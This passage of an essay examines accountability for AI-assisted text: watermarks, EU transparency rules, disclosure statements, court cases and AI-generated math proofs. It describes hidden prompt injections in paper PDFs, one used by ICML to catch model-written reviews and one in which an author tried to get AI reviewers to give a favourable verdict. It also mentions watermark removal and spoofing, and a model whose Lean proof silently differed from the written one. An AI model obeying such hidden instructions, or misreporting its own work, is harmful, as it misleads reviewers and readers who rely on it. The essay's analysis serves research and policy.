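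The watermark also fails to record deletions, because it applies only to words that the model chooses. If the analyst had asked Claude to copy out the sentence without "may", a detector would have had almost nothing to find.

A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and that it doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. Light editing probably leaves some of the pattern, but a complete rewrite removes it. In a pipeline that uses models from several companies, a reader might therefore find the mark of whichever model reworded the text last, or no mark.

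Anthropic has since extended the scheme to older models. Its help page lists watermarks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as well as newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. For some other models, including Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable when a user changes the settings that control how the model samples words. Most readers can't check for the mark, because Anthropic offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and independent researchers, and to some business customers.

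According to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, Google said in August that it marked text from its Gemini app and website, while OpenAI's page on provenance listed images and audio but not text. A missing watermark was therefore poor evidence that a person had written something.

### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible.

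The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the amendments were in force by late July. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

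Article 50(2) helps people find out whether a machine produced a text, but it doesn't require anything like the relapse record. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. They also exclude intermediate reasoning and messages between agents from the marking requirement, as long as no person sees them. So a provider would have to mark the drafting agent's text when it reached the analyst, if it was long enough, but not the earlier handoff in which the age group and time limit disappeared. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

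The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Correcting the analyst's commas would be exempt, but deleting "may" arguably wouldn't be, because that changes what the sentence claims. The provider could still reply that marking this edit wasn't technically feasible, since a watermark can hardly mark a missing word.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content gives more detailed rules. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, while providers that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Code generally requires at least two layers of marking, but only one for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. The Code requires a watermark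 on such text only above 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 150 English words. A model could therefore write the relapse sentence and a short paragraph around it without any mark.

According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code restricts access to less reliable detection methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. This may prevent people from accusing writers based on doubtful results, but it also means an ordinary reader of the relapse report has to ask a specialist to check it.

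Anthropic marks Claude's translations because Claude chooses every word, although the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI-generated translations among the outputs that the Commission's guidelines exempt from marking. If a researcher writes a report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the English version will carry a mark even though every claim in it is hers.

Article 50(4) separately requires labels that readers can see, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

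### Two unusually full disclosures

Some writers already disclose more than any of these rules require. Bronder ends his paper on tool results by stating what each contributor did. He chose the research questions, made the final decisions about design and interpretation, and accepts responsibility for the paper. ChatGPT Sol 5.6 was the "research architect", compared the manuscript with the stored data, and drafted and revised the text. Claude Fable 5 reviewed and edited the paper, and combined three reports by Claude Opus 5 on the paper's statistics, structure and scope of claims.

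The paper even has a table similar to the row on what the source supports, listing each main result beside the conclusions that it does and doesn't justify. For example, the repeat of his first comparison justifies saying that the difference occurred again, but not that its size is stable.

So a reader who doubts one of Bronder's conclusions knows whom to ask and what evidence he relies on. She still can't find out whether he or ChatGPT first proposed the conclusion, whether a reviewing model persuaded him to soften it, or what errors the three reports found. The statement assigns roles for the paper as a whole, and "drafted and revised the paper" could apply to any sentence in it. She can't check the raw evidence either, because Bronder kept it private. It contains details of his organisation and network that he would have to remove before releasing it.

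A program checked 26 of his 28 references and found no errors, but he acknowledges that this doesn't show that every source supports the claims near it.

In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable describes her process rather than assigning roles. She wrote the first draft of her article by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe it without changing anything, approved its copy-edits one at a time and asked it to criticise her argument. Then she worked through its criticisms, made small edits of her own and added a new conclusion.

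Cable's ten-step account makes it easy to believe that the article expresses her views. But a reader can't tell whether the new conclusion answers one of ChatGPT's criticisms or was her own idea. She may not be sure herself, so a record that forced her to choose could be less accurate than one that allowed "prompted by a model's criticism" as an answer.

### Forgery, surveillance and lost trust

Records of origin create new ways to deceive. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* reports that researchers have removed and spoofed similar watermarks. Removing a mark hides a model's involvement. Spoofing one makes it seem that a model produced text it had no part in writing, which somebody could use to discredit an honest writer.

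A signed record can contain a false statement even if its cryptography is intact. The department head could click "endorse" beside forty claims without reading them, and each signature would be genuine. Timestamps would help a little, since forty endorsements in one minute would look suspicious, but she could leave the page open for two hours. Srivastava accepts that people could simulate edits to obtain a proof-of-interaction. He argues only that such systems make deception harder and leave an audit trail, which seems the most one can expect.

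The more a record contains, the more it exposes the people who write. Anthropic's watermark identifies no one, but the relapse record shows which word the analyst deleted and why. His manager could use that record to count his edits or read his abandoned drafts. The danger is greater for a journalist, because a complete record of a claim's origin might identify a confidential source.

One partial solution is for the company to keep the full record private and print only a fingerprint of it in the report, a short code computed from the record. If a dispute arises, the company shows the record to an auditor, who recomputes the code. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since publication. The company should add some random characters to the record before computing the code. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the rest of the record could identify the analyst by trying every employee's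 name until one produced a match. Readers still have to trust the auditor, and the fingerprint can't show that the record was true to begin with.

Writers may also lose readers' trust by disclosing that they used AI. Search Engine Journal describes complaints from people who use Claude to edit their own work and don't want the result to carry a mark. Cable thinks even a few supposed signs of AI, such as dashes, can now make readers distrust a carefully researched text.

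Whether that distrust is reasonable depends on who discloses. Suppose 100 consultants each write a report with the same number of claims, and 60 of them use a model. Thirty of these disclose it and check their claims carefully, and 5% of their claims are wrong. The other 30 conceal it and check little, and 15% of their claims are wrong. The 40 who work without a model also get 5% wrong. The error rate in the 70 reports without a disclosure is then (30 × 15% + 40 × 5%) / 70, or about 9.3%. A client who avoided the disclosed reports would be choosing reports with more errors on average, and would give the careful consultants a reason to stop disclosing.

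The result would be different if the consultants who disclosed were no more careful than those who concealed, and the client cannot tell from the words "AI-assisted" whether they were more careful. She could check a note such as "A model drafted this sentence, and the analyst compared it with the trial on 3 May".

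## Who must answer for the claim

A note that the analyst compared a sentence with the trial on 3 May is useful partly because it names someone who checked. An institution could build a rule on that alone, requiring a named person or organisation to defend, correct or withdraw a claim regardless of who wrote it or how. Newspapers have long treated unsigned editorials this way. A reader who objects to one can write to the editor without knowing which journalist drafted it.

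A rule that a named person must answer for a claim works even when nobody can reconstruct what a person and a model each contributed. A newspaper editor who answers for an editorial has usually read it and could have changed it. But the rule is much less useful if the named person knows no more about the claim than the reader does.

### Judgments that nobody owns

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that institutions overlook "unowned judgment", where a model has shaped an evaluation, claim or decision and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye thinks they focus on the wrong questions when they ask whether someone used AI, whether that person disclosed it and whether they could detect undisclosed use.

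Suppose two people review a scientific paper. One works out her own objections and has a model tidy her prose. The other submits objections that a model produced, without knowing whether they are right. Both would tick the same box on a form that asks whether they used AI. Ye would also accept an objection that came from a model if the reviewer had assessed it independently, agreed with it and could defend it, so a reviewer can answer for a judgment that she didn't originate.

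Ye recommends "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution picks the judgments that matter most, and for each one a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Nobody has to keep a record of every prompt. In peer review, these judgments might be about the paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. In journalism, they might include how a story frames the facts and interprets its sources.

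The company in the relapse example could have added a checkpoint for how strongly the report states the drug's effect. The department head would then have had to explain why the report says "halves", which she couldn't have done without checking the trial. This would have exposed the problem even if no software had logged the deletion of "may", because she would have had to defend the final wording.

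Choosing the checkpoints in advance is difficult. When the summarising agent dropped "within six months", it seemed only to be shortening a sentence, and few companies would think to put a checkpoint there. Ye's paper is a position paper, so it offers no evidence that checkpoints work. It also doesn't explain how an institution would find out whether a person could defend a judgment. The institution could start by asking the person to restate the claim and give reasons for it.

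### What the ICML case left unsettled

In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had broken its rules on AI while reviewing other people's work.

ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

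Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers caught reviewers who violated the policies. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper, telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only pointed out the hidden text. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

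They found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", designated to review in connection with a submission of their own, and those submissions were the ones ICML rejected.

This is very strong evidence that the reviewers used a model, but not of what they used it for. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who wrote her own criticisms, then gave a model the PDF and asked it to polish her notes, could have triggered the same phrases as someone who pasted in a complete review written by the model. Policy B would have allowed the polishing.

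The absence of the phrases also doesn't show that a reviewer could defend her review. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could delete the phrases, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. It also couldn't detect careless reviews written by hand. Authors have used hidden instructions too, to get better reviews. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper in which a figure contained a request, in tiny text, for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The publisher retracted the paper.

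In ICML's defence, it was punishing people for breaking a promise, and evidence that they had used a model was enough to prove that. It also has a rule much like the one Ye wants. Under both policies, reviewers are fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and can face discipline for invented content. Hidden phrases can't enforce this rule, so somebody would have to question reviewers about their objections. If 795 reviews were 1% of the total, there were about 80,000, and ten minutes of questions on each would take more than 13,000 hours. Questioning reviewers about a random 1% of reviews would take about 130 hours.

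The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of a language model and makes them responsible for its outputs. A reviewer who discloses this use can therefore still face sanctions for a false claim in the model's output.

### Rules that already name someone

Journals, courts and legislators have given different answers to the question of who must answer for text that a model helped to write.

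| Setting | Who answers | Must anyone have checked the text? | What can happen if nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The human authors | Yes, the authors must | Correction or retraction |
| Court filing | The lawyer who signs or files it | Yes, the lawyer must make reasonable inquiries | A fine or referral to a regulator |
| AI-generated text on matters of public interest in the EU | Whoever holds editorial responsibility | Only if the publisher wants to leave out the AI label | A fine for leaving out the label |
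| Company chatbot | The company | The company must take reasonable care | Compensation |
| Defamation by a chatbot | Sometimes the developer | It depends on the country's law | Damages, an injunction or nothing |

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) both hold that a model can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The ICMJE requires each human author to approve the final version and to agree to be accountable for the whole work, by ensuring that questions about any part are investigated and resolved. This duty is sensible for a large team, because a statistician on a surgical trial doesn't have to understand the surgery but can't ignore a question about it.

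Journals mostly enforce these rules after publication, and many authors evidently don't check their references. According to Retraction Watch, an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found that one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though that doesn't prove models invented every reference. One journal's editors published an editorial with several fake references, and the publisher retracted it when the editors couldn't explain how the references got there.

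Lawyers have a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries. She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. A judge can penalise her for breaking this rule. By that standard, the department head would have been at fault as soon as she signed the relapse report unread, even if the claim had been true.

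*Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a 2025 High Court decision in London, shows how little a claim's origin can matter under such a duty. A solicitor had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. Although the source of the false citations was known, the court held that a lawyer can't rely on a client for the accuracy of legal citations, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator. This duty is easier to meet because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in minutes. It would be harder to meet for claims that take weeks to check.

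Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act uses answerability differently. It exempts a publisher from labelling AI-generated text on matters of public interest if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Without the label, readers have less information about the text's origin, but somebody is answerable to them for it.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the review, and the article doesn't specify what a reviewer must check. The analyst read the relapse sentence and edited it for style, which made the claim less accurate, but his company could still argue that this was human review. Under the rule, a company can be fined for omitting the label but not for publishing a falsehood.

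When a chatbot speaks to customers for a company, the company is the obvious party to answer for what it says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him, and he didn't have to find out who had built or instructed the chatbot. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

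Liability for defamation is less settled. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. Among its reasons were that ChatGPT had warned about errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters couldn't show negligence or any loss. The Hamburg Regional Court was stricter the same year. After xAI's chatbot Grok claimed that the campaign group Campact received public money, the court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading the claim.

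A warning about errors may therefore reduce what a developer must answer for, at least when the reader has reason to doubt the output. The drug company probably couldn't protect itself in the same way by printing "AI may make mistakes" at the bottom of the relapse report, because doctors would read a finished document under the company's name, with no sign of which sentences to doubt.

### Empty signatures and misplaced blame

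A signature can be empty, as the department head's was. Even an empty signature gives a misled doctor somebody to complain to, but a signature doesn't make the claim more likely to be true unless signing without checking carries some risk. Suppose checking a report takes two hours, and an auditor questions the signatories of one report in twenty. If everyone who hasn't checked fails the questioning, a purely selfish signatory will check only if the penalty is worse than 40 hours of work. If half of them pass by bluffing, the penalty has to be worse than 80 hours of work. Most people aren't purely selfish, but those who sign hundreds of reports may come to treat signing as a formality.

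Harsher penalties create another problem, because the person who signs may have had little control over what she signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a failed technological system absorbs the blame and protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

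A company could easily make its staff answer for claims they don't have time to check. If it gives an employee an hour to approve a report with forty claims, she has 90 seconds to find each claim's source and check it. If she also can't delay publication, her signature mainly protects her managers from blame.

The best reply separates the duty to correct a claim from blame for getting it wrong. Readers need someone to correct the relapse report, and the company can do that no matter who was at fault. Whether it should then discipline the department head depends on whether she had the time, access and authority to do better. Air Canada paid its customer without anyone having to decide which employee was to blame. Ye also treats accountability as broader than blame, including the duties to explain an error and revise the decision.

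ICML's penalty is harder to defend on these grounds. When ICML rejected a reviewer's paper, any co-authors lost the paper too, although they presumably had no control over her reviews. Arguably, they had accepted the conference's terms when they submitted, which may justify the rejection as a condition of entry but doesn't make them blameworthy.

The person who answers for a model's work may get little credit when the work is good. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that users can deserve full blame for harmful output they carelessly pass on, but less credit for good output because they contributed less effort and skill.

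It seems fair that someone can be responsible for a claim without getting credit for it. An editor, for example, has to correct a reporter's mistake but doesn't win the reporter's prize. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that having the final say over a work isn't enough to make someone its author, and that her reasons must also have shaped how it developed. By that test, someone who only picks the best of three drafts would not be its author, but she would still have to answer for it if she published it.

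In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from one of its models in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but credits the arguments to its system. It says that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about.

That was easy for a company whose product gained from the credit, but an employee who says the same about her own work may be worse off for it. Ye describes interviews with managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms. People there widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate, but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which everyone hides their own methods and sees only other people's finished work. An editor who has to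 answer for an article then doesn't know which parts need extra checking.

Employers could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by giving credit for checking, for example by naming the person who verified an article's sources. But good checking is hard to see, because a reader of an accurate article can't tell whether someone caught five errors or there were none to catch.

### When a check can replace a speaker

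A reader who can check a claim herself, like the friend in Moran's example who follows a mathematical proof, may not need anyone to answer for it. Mathematics is therefore the best field in which to ask whether a model's claims need a speaker.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

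Anyone can check those results by running the Lean code, and if it passes, they don't have to trust the model or OpenAI about the logic. For the rest, a reader has to work through the proof or rely on somebody who has. OpenAI wrote in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that for research-level problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company will withdraw any manuscript it can't fix. So OpenAI has agreed to correct and withdraw claims, but has left other mathematicians to find out which unchecked proofs anyone could defend.

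OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, and it revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also undermined. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version, and a specialist who needed a week for each would take more than four years. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician, Alex Townsend, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with the claims that require the least trust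 in anyone's word.

Lean would have rejected a formal proof that relied on the sign error, but a written proof can contain an error that its Lean version doesn't. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. A reader who saw the written proof labelled "verified in Lean" would have been wrong to trust it.

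Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a different OpenAI proof, published in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One step in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

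"This theorem is true" and "this paper proves it" are therefore separate claims, and a Lean check may support only the first. If the formal theorem differs from the one in the text, the check supports neither. Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, an open collection of conjectures written in Lean, invites people to fix "misformalisations". Someone who understands both versions of the theorem has to compare them and answer for the comparison.

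Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect general method, but a person can still compare one theorem with its translation. *Unit* (2026) presents software designed to make that comparison easier by lining up the lemmas and intermediate claims of a detailed written proof with parts of the formal one. Its reports show a reader where to look, but they can't establish that the two arguments match.

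A proof checker such as Lean doesn't detect missing citations. All ten of OpenAI's August results came with Lean versions, but Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The theorems could be correct even if the implied claim that the ideas were new is false.

Outside mathematics, a check can often cover part of a claim. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes that a chatbot should answer yes or no to a high-stakes question only if it can supply grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". Suppose a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The citizen may accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, and still ask why corruption becomes serious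 at $500,000. Jülich thinks the institutions that set this threshold have to defend it, and that the chatbot can't do so for them.

The company could have adopted a similar rule for its pipeline, under which a report may state that a drug works only if the 95% confidence interval excludes the value for no effect. The interval from the relapse trial includes that value, so the result would have been "Undetermined". Any reader with the counts could repeat that calculation without trusting the department head, the analyst or the agents. The reader would still need the company to defend its choice of 95%, and would have to trust the investigators' counts.
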